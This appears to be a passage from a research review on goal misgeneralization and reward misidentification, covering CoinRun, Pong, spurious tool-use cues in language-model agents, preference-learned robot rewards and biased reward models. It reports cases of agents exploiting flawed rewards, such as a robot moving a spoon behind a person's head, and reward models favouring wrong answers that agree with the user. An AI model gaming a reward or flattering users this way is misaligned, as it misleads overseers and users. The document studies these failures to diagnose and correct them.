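Lan and colleagues used these estimates to build a remedy, self-trajectory augmentation. It starts some training episodes from states the agent reached earlier, choosing those with the lowest current value estimates. When SAC agents were placed in humanoid states reached by other SAC agents, the method cut their failure rate from 38.0% to 5.8%, with no loss in ordinary performance. Choosing the earlier states at random cut it only to 19.7%.

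They also tried starting episodes from the states of separately trained agents. Using sixteen such agents lowered the rate to 13.2%, but using only one raised it to 55.7%, perhaps because the learner overfitted to that agent's runs. Self-trajectory augmentation keeps old situations in the training data, as a large replay buffer does, but it also lets the improved agent practise in them again. It requires a simulator that can return to any earlier state.

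### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels without limit. The character starts on the far left and has to avoid obstacles to reach a coin on the far right, which is the only source of reward. The variety of levels prevents an agent from memorizing them, but the coin is in the same relative place in every level.

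Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but earns little reward because it behaves as if it were pursuing some other objective. Suau and colleagues say this result differs from policy confounding because the researchers had planted the correlation. In CoinRun the correlation was part of the original game, but the distinction still holds because the game's designers chose where the coin lies and the agent's policy doesn't affect its position.

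The raw success rate can be misleading because an agent running to the right sometimes hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 standard levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference may come only from better avoidance of monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison with an invisible coin. Their agents missed the coin slightly less often than a policy that ignored it would have, so the coin may have had a small influence on them.

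In this game, agents went for the coin far more reliably when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of training levels. An agent that only runs right would lose the reward in fewer than 1% of all training levels, assuming it misses a randomly placed coin about 45% of the time, as the baseline did. This slight disadvantage was enough to change what the agents learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and co-authors, 2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level also learned to find it everywhere else.

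In other games, agents need more varied training before they stop relying on a spurious cue. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

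In another maze the target was a yellow diagonal line. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, they chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had always gone together in training, so the training data can't determine which choice is right. Another game had keys and chests, and agents were rewarded only for opening chests. Agents that had trained with too few keys collected every key before opening the remaining chests, even when keys were plentiful. Keys are a cause of reward, not just a correlate, so these agents had the right feature but gave it too much weight.

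*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* proposes a method for agents whose labelled training data never varied the coin's position. The agent keeps learning on levels with the coin in new places but receives no reward information there. The paper shows it going back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent gets stuck. The method still needs observations in which the coin is somewhere other than the end of the level, information that a single environment can't provide.

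The standard agents may have failed to represent the coin, or they may have represented it but ignored it. Langosco and colleagues found that two parts of the same agent had learned different proxies. The actor, which chooses the moves, had learned to go right, while the critic, which estimates values, had learned to value a location. If the two share an encoder, as they do in many implementations, it contains at least the information both need, and testing only the actions would miss some of it. A probe for the coin's position, tested on levels with the coin in random places, would help show whether the standard agents represented the coin. The success of the 2% mixture doesn't answer this question, because those agents could have learned a different encoder from the start.

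### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In the Atari version of Pong, the computer opponent always moves its paddle towards the height of the ball. This paddle is much larger than the ball, and an agent can return many shots by keeping its own paddle level with the opponent's. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) raised this possibility after training agents against two opponents, one that always tracked the ball and one that moved at random while the ball was travelling away from it. Agents trained against the constant tracker learned a much better policy and frequently won with the full 21 points, but they appeared to use its paddle as an extra indicator of where the ball was. The paper described them as unsuitable for playing against people.

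Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether an agent relied on the opponent's paddle by hiding the paddle while leaving the opponent active. An agent that had scored highly in the ordinary game then failed even to catch the ball, although its saliency maps from that game had looked sensible. A map that highlights the ball and both paddles is consistent with either tracking the ball or copying the opponent, a weakness of saliency maps that Atrey and colleagues described.

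Whether a shot scores in Pong depends on where the opponent's paddle is. A good agent might aim away from the paddle and would lose some points if it couldn't see it. Catching the ball depends only on the ball, so the failure to catch it is more informative than a lower score would be. The Causal-DQN agent won at Pong with the opponent's paddle masked, so strong play doesn't require seeing it.

Hiding the paddle also creates a screen that the agent has never seen, which could make it fail for other reasons. Delfosse and colleagues therefore included a second variant in which the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. This keeps every object visible and removes only the correlation between the positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle while the ball travels toward the agent. A failure in this variant is better evidence that the agent relies on that correlation.

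Delfosse and colleagues' remedy is an agent that receives the position and other properties of each object, computes relations such as distances and speeds, and uses them to choose its actions. Because these relations are understandable to a person, someone can delete the vertical distance between the two paddles from the agent's inputs. Delfosse and colleagues report that this kind of guidance corrected the problem in Pong. In their experiments, software extracted the object positions from the game, so the agent didn't have to learn to find the ball in an image. The person has to know which relation to delete, and deleting it is safe only if the agent doesn't need it for anything else.

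An agent that receives the ball's coordinates as input and still follows the opponent's paddle must be losing or ignoring the ball's position at a later stage. An image-based agent could have lost it in the first layers, since the ball is small and the paddle was an adequate substitute. Retraining only the last layers on the version with the stopping opponent could show which happened. If this restored the agent's ability to catch the ball, the encoder had kept the ball's position and the policy had ignored it. If it failed but a network trained from scratch on that version succeeded, the encoder had probably lost the position.

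## Experiments on language-model agents and learned rewards

A language-model agent receives its task as text and acts by writing text, such as a search query or a short program. Irrelevant wording in the prompt can then become a proxy, as the timer did in Sonic. Many language-model systems also use a trained model to compute the reward, and that model can rely on proxies too.

### A cue that triggers needless searches

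In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematical problems. The agent could search the web, which helps with factual questions, or run Python code, which helps with mathematics. In each training run, the researchers added one cue to every question of one kind. Three of the cues suggested searching: a label that imitated an entry in a web index, the label "reference", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, a format common in systems that retrieve documents. The agent received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, whichever tools it used.

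After 30 training steps, Yang and colleagues tested the agents on mathematics, giving them each problem once with the cue and once without. These are the results on grade-school problems for agents trained with the cue on the factual questions.

| Cue | Searches with cue, without | Accuracy with cue, without |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 40.1%, 0.9% | 83.0%, 84.4% |
| Reference label | 21.3%, 1.2% | 86.4%, 89.2% |
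| Answer-format instruction | 9.5%, 0.0% | 81.6%, 93.4% |

The web-index label raised the search rate by 39.2 percentage points. On a harder set of problems, the three cues raised it by 7.7 to 21.7 points. Training with the cues created this link between cues and searching. The original model almost never searched on mathematics problems, and agents trained without a cue searched at most 1.8 points more often when one appeared.

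Yang and colleagues warn that such shortcuts can go unnoticed, since an agent can search, ignore the result and still answer correctly. The web-index label fits this warning, since it lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. The answer-format instruction lowered accuracy by 11.8 points, which any ordinary evaluation with that instruction would have detected. The extra searches can't explain all of this loss, because they occurred on 9.5% of problems and so could have lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 points. The instruction must have changed something else too, perhaps how much the agent reasoned before answering, since in training it had always accompanied factual questions.

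The experiment tested how a single feature affects behaviour, and the researchers did not examine the network's internal activity. But an agent that solves 83% of the problems with the web-index label in place must have kept most of the mathematical content. Its representation had room for both the label and the causally relevant content, and the agent chose its tool based on the label.

### Competence and shortcuts

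In the reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues attached cues that suggested programming, such as the header of a Python notebook cell, to the mathematical problems and then tested for needless Python use on factual questions. The cues had little effect. They also swapped the cues, attaching programming cues to factual questions and search cues to mathematical problems. The table shows how much each type of cue increased use of the tool it had accompanied in training, measured on the kind of question it had not accompanied.

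| Cue | Search (factual questions in training) | Python (mathematics in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests that tool | +7.7 to +39.2 points | −0.3 to +5.2 points |
| Suggests the other tool | 0.0 to +3.5 points | −1.2 to +2.2 points |

Most of the 5.2-point increase in Python use did not come from a learned shortcut, because the same cue raised Python use by 4.1 points in an agent that had never trained with it.

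Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between the columns to the agent's competence with each tool. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. They conclude that a shortcut forms only for a tool that the agent has learned to use reliably, and suggest that more capable agents may therefore be more vulnerable. But their twelve combinations of cue and task included only one tool that the agent learned to use well and one that it didn't, so any other difference between searching and programming could explain the result equally well.

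One alternative explanation comes from the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO has the agent attempt each question several times, here eight, and reinforces the attempts that earn more than the group's average. Suppose the agent searches in four attempts, which succeed, and doesn't search in the other four, which fail. The update then makes searching more likely after that prompt, which includes the cue. If using Python makes no difference to success, no such update links the cue to Python. The same would be true if the agent already used Python perfectly, because all eight attempts would earn the same reward. On this account, shortcuts depend on how much using a tool still improves the reward during training, so a highly competent agent might not learn them.

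The two tests also differ in the agent's earlier success with tools. On factual questions, the agent had just learned that searching works, so the cue would have to make it switch to Python. On mathematics, it had made little progress with any tool. Training a model that learns Python well but searching badly would help distinguish between these explanations.

The swapped cues show that learning to search isn't enough to make the agent rely heavily on a cue. The agent learned to search regardless of which cue accompanied the factual questions, and every cue predicted those questions perfectly, but only the cues that suggested searching had a large effect. When two features fit the training data equally well, a language model's earlier training can influence which one it uses.

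Somewhat weaker correlations also produced shortcuts. With the answer-format instruction, searches on the harder problems still rose by 11.7 points when 20% of the cued training questions were mathematical, but the effect disappeared at 30%. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the exact threshold is uncertain. In CoinRun, moving the coin in only 2% of levels was enough to prevent the shortcut. A likely reason for the difference is that an agent that ran past the coin lost the reward, whereas a needless search usually carried no penalty.

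Their remedy subtracts 0.5 from the agent's reward for each unnecessary search. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges whether a competent model could have answered the question without the tool. A search judged unnecessary then increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points. With this penalty, the agents searched on at most 0.3% of mathematical problems, with or without the cue, and accuracy on the cued grade-school problems rose to about 92%.

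Yang and colleagues report the penalized agents' results only on mathematics, where an agent that had stopped searching entirely would look just as good. Results on factual questions would show whether the agents had learned when to search. The penalty also makes the reward depend on another model's judgement, and if that model responds to superficial features, the agent will learn to produce them.

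### Rewards learned from comparisons

For many tasks, such as writing a helpful answer, nobody can write down the reward as a formula. Developers instead train a reward model, often from people's choices between two answers or two recorded runs. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}},$$

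where $r$ is the reward. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains a language model to earn as much of this reward as possible.

Suppose that in every recorded comparison, the better answer is also longer, and the difference in length equals the difference in quality. A reward model that computes $r = 0.8 \times \text{quality} + 0.2 \times \text{length}$ then ranks every pair correctly, including held-out pairs. However, it gives a reward of 1 to an answer with quality 1 and length 1, and a reward of 2 to an answer with quality 0 and length 10. No answer like the second appeared in the comparisons, but optimization leads the policy to it because its reward is higher. A proxy in the reward thus gives the agent an incentive to create unusual situations, while a proxy in the agent's own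 representation does harm when the agent happens to encounter them.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* is an early systematic study of this problem by Tien, He and colleagues (2022). They used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person and scratching an itch. Each had a known true reward, from which they generated 52,326 comparisons. They then trained one policy on the reward learned from these comparisons and another on the true reward.

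| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Learned reward's score for the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0, 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2, 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6, 10.3 |

Tien and colleagues use the term reward misidentification for cases where a learned reward predicts held-out preferences well but leads to poor behaviour when a policy optimizes it. The last column shows that the learned reward scored the bad policy higher in every task, which rules out a failure of reinforcement learning as the cause.

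In the reaching task, good recorded runs had slightly higher joint speeds, so the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved its performance. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in the feeding task, where the main error involved a causal variable. Nearly all recorded runs brought the spoon towards the mouth from in front, so the reward model learned to favour a lower signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a shorter distance. Moving the spoon behind the person's head then earned more reward than feeding them.

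Another experiment hid the food from the reward model, and success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, even though it couldn't observe the food either. An abstraction can therefore be good enough for choosing actions but too coarse for judging them. The true reward gave the policy the missing information during training, which a reward model without access to the food couldn't do.

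Tien and colleagues also tried penalizing the policy for moving away from the situations in the recorded data. The policy exploited the penalty too, and performance got worse. The preferences were synthetic and the reward networks small, so the percentages don't apply to current language models. In later work on language models, however, optimizing against reward models with high held-out accuracy has also led to poor performance.

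### Misread and mistaken rewards

The CoinRun agent was correctly rewarded for reaching the coin, but it learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. The spinning robot arm did what its reward favored, but the reward itself was wrong. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this second problem reward confusion because the confusion arises while learning the reward.

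We can tell a misread reward from a mistaken one by scoring the behaviour with the reward function used in training. The CoinRun agent earns nothing for running past the coin, whereas the spinning arm earns 45.0, over thirteen times what a competent policy gets. More varied training under the same reward can correct a misreading, as moving the coin did. A mistaken reward has to be changed, because further training makes the policy better at pursuing the mistake. A system can have both faults, because an agent can also misread a learned reward.

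The loss of accuracy under the answer-format instruction is a misreading, since the agent earned less training reward. Needless searching under the web-index label is a borderline case, because the agent earned almost as much as before. Its reward didn't distinguish between searching and not searching, and Yang and colleagues fixed this by changing the reward.

### Rewards inferred from several experts

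Inverse reinforcement learning is another way to learn a reward. It searches for one that would make the behaviour in expert demonstrations a good choice. If most of the recorded experts happened to take the same route to a goal, the method may reward the route itself.

Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, apply the idea behind invariant causal prediction to this problem by treating each expert as a separate environment. The experts share a goal but have different habits, so a reward that explains all of them should depend on the goal. Using the penalty from invariant risk minimization, they derive for each expert $e$ the term

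$$\big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_e[\varphi] - \mathbb{E}_{r}[\varphi] \,\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\varphi$ is the learned description of a path. The first average is over the expert's own paths and the second over the paths that the learned reward $r$ favours. If one expert always keeps left and another always keeps right, no single prediction about the side of the road can match both, so the penalty encourages the encoder to discard that feature.

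In a small grid world, ordinary methods assigned reward to the most frequently demonstrated routes, while the penalized method learned a reward that reflected all of them. Ovinnikov and colleagues then learned rewards for simulated robots from ten expert runs each. They changed the robots' body mass and trained new policies on the learned rewards. The table gives the average true reward these policies earned when the reward was learned with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, one of three base methods.

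| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The smoothness penalty, which stops the reward from changing sharply between similar inputs, is unrelated to causality, yet it accounts for most of the improvement in three of the five robots. Results also varied widely between runs, particularly for the ant. Ovinnikov and colleagues chose the strength of the invariance penalty separately for each robot from among the best-performing values, and they describe the need for this tuning as the method's main limitation. A developer who doesn't have the true reward can't tune the penalty this way.

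These demonstrations varied because of random noise in the experts' actions, so the robot results don't show the method rejecting an identified proxy. The method also could not reject a habit that all the experts share. If every expert brings the spoon to the mouth from the front, the signed difference between spoon and mouth is as invariant across experts as the distance.

### What reward models for language models give credit for

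In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four near the top of a public ranking and an older one based on the DeBERTa network. For each of a set of grade-school math problems, they compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words with two correct answers, one concise (about 171 words) and one verbose (about 477 words). A reward model that judges correctness should score the two correct answers above the incorrect one equally often.

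None of the five did. The DeBERTa model chose the correct answer no more often than chance when it was concise, but strongly favoured it when it was verbose. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were less likely to choose a correct answer when it was verbose. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to this.

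Accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. All five reward models favoured certain positions in a list of options. Their rewards also correlated weakly with how typical an answer was of particular language models' writing. The correlation was about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for some of those language models.

To test whether reward models favor answers that agree with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that each model answered correctly without a suggestion from the user. They then added the user's suggestion to the prompt and recorded how often the model preferred the suggested answer.

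| Reward model | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 60.2% | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84.0% | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 95.9% | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 99.6% | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.3% | 30.8% |

Whether the suggested answer was right or wrong had almost no effect on how often the DeBERTa model chose it. The other models chose right suggestions more often than wrong ones, but even the best of them preferred a wrong one nearly a quarter of the time. They had answered the same questions correctly without the suggestion, so not knowing the answers doesn't explain these errors.

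### Removing a feature from the reward model

Fein and colleagues tried to repair the models without retraining them. For length, they averaged the network's final internal activity over verbose correct answers, did the same for concise ones and took the difference. This gives a direction $p$, scaled to length 1, that represents verbosity. They then removed that direction from the activity $h$ produced by any new answer:

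$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

The correction narrowed the gap between verbose and concise answers. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and reward on a separate benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on that benchmark across the five models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Similar corrections reduced the bias against uncertainty in all five models and the effect of position in three.

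The method failed for agreement because it couldn't make the models prefer wrong suggestions less often without also weakening helpful agreement or causing other losses. Users are often right, so agreement and correctness overlap in the network's activity, like the blocks' colour and weight when an encoder combined them into one number. Removing the direction they share removes part of the cause, correctness, along with the proxy, agreement.

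Other methods build the separation into training. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, which divides the network's representation of an answer into two parts. The reward depends only on the "causal" part, and the other part is supposed to hold features such as length. A second predictor is trained to recover people's preferences from the non-causal part, while the encoder is trained to prevent this. Another term in the training objective requires the two parts together to retain all the original information. The paper reports more accurate reward models, better results after RLHF, and less sensitivity to length and flattery on mathematics and dialogue tasks.

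However, the objective doesn't quite match the causal description. It separates information that predicts preference from information that doesn't, so it treats a good proxy as causal. For example, if longer answers usually win in the training data, length predicts preference. The second predictor then forces length out of the non-causal part, and the requirement to retain information pushes it into the causal part. The reported improvements may be real, but they could come from limiting how much information reaches the reward rather than from discovering causes.

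Planting a proxy in the training data gives a clearer test. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) paired correct answers with the phrase "Yes, you are right." in training, then changed how often they appeared together. In the worst case, an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell to 47%, close to the 49% of random rewards. With a planted link between a concept and the preferred answer, it fell to 31%. Accuracy that far below chance means the proxy was leading the model to wrong answers. The paper reports that its method, which learns a representation free of the planted bias, generalized well when the link to the phrase changed. In a similar test with flattering but wrong answers, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that its method was the most consistent of three. In both papers, the group that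 proposed the method also designed and ran the test.

### When the pressure moves to another feature

These corrections all change the reward model, but the policy trained on it is what ultimately matters. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one proxy can lead the policy to exploit another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with one of the reward models above, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token (unit of text) the model wrote. They used four random seeds for each penalty strength.

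| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less factually accurate. Its stated confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the correction a success. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor factual accuracy, which shows that the penalty caused the change.

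A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that before training, the length and confidence of a policy's answers are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and have correlation $\rho$. The reward is their sum, and training includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy, as RLHF usually does. If the penalty has coefficient 1, training raises average length and average confidence by $1+\rho$ each. If we remove length from the reward, average length changes by $\rho$ and average confidence by 1.

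If confident answers tend to be shorter, with $\rho = -0.5$, removing length from the reward doubles the increase in confidence, from 0.5 to 1. If $\rho = 0.5$, the same correction reduces the increase from 1.5 to 1. The outcome depends on a correlation in the starting policy's own answers, which a benchmark made of other models' answers cannot measure. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that a successful correction, a move to another proxy and an overcorrection can be identical on every score computed from a fixed set of answers, even if the true reward of each answer is known.

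They also prove that measuring the true reward and every other spurious feature in the trained policy's answers is enough to distinguish the outcomes. This follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes, and applying it requires a complete list of spurious features, which nobody has. It is still useful to train a policy, or at least select the highest-scoring of many candidate answers, and then check features that the correction didn't target. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published studies of such corrections, and none reported enough to rule out a move to another proxy.

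Their own experiment doesn't fully establish that the change occurred because the reward model scores confident answers higher. Admitting uncertainty takes words, so a length penalty discourages it even if the reward model scores confident and uncertain answers equally. Applying the same penalty to a reward model with the uncertainty direction removed would distinguish the two explanations.

They also retested two published corrections by selecting the highest-scoring of many candidate answers. The first, by Huang and co-authors, adjusts rewards according to length. It cut the average correlation between length and reward across all answers from 0.32 to 0.04. But selection compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts all four newer reward models penalized length on general instructions after the correction, three of them with a stronger correlation than before. One reward model's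 accuracy on mathematics fell by 3.6 points. The second correction, by Fein and colleagues, removes the length direction. It improved results for four of the five reward models and failed for the fifth. Lamparth and Fein worked on both papers, so this retest is not an independent check of the second correction.
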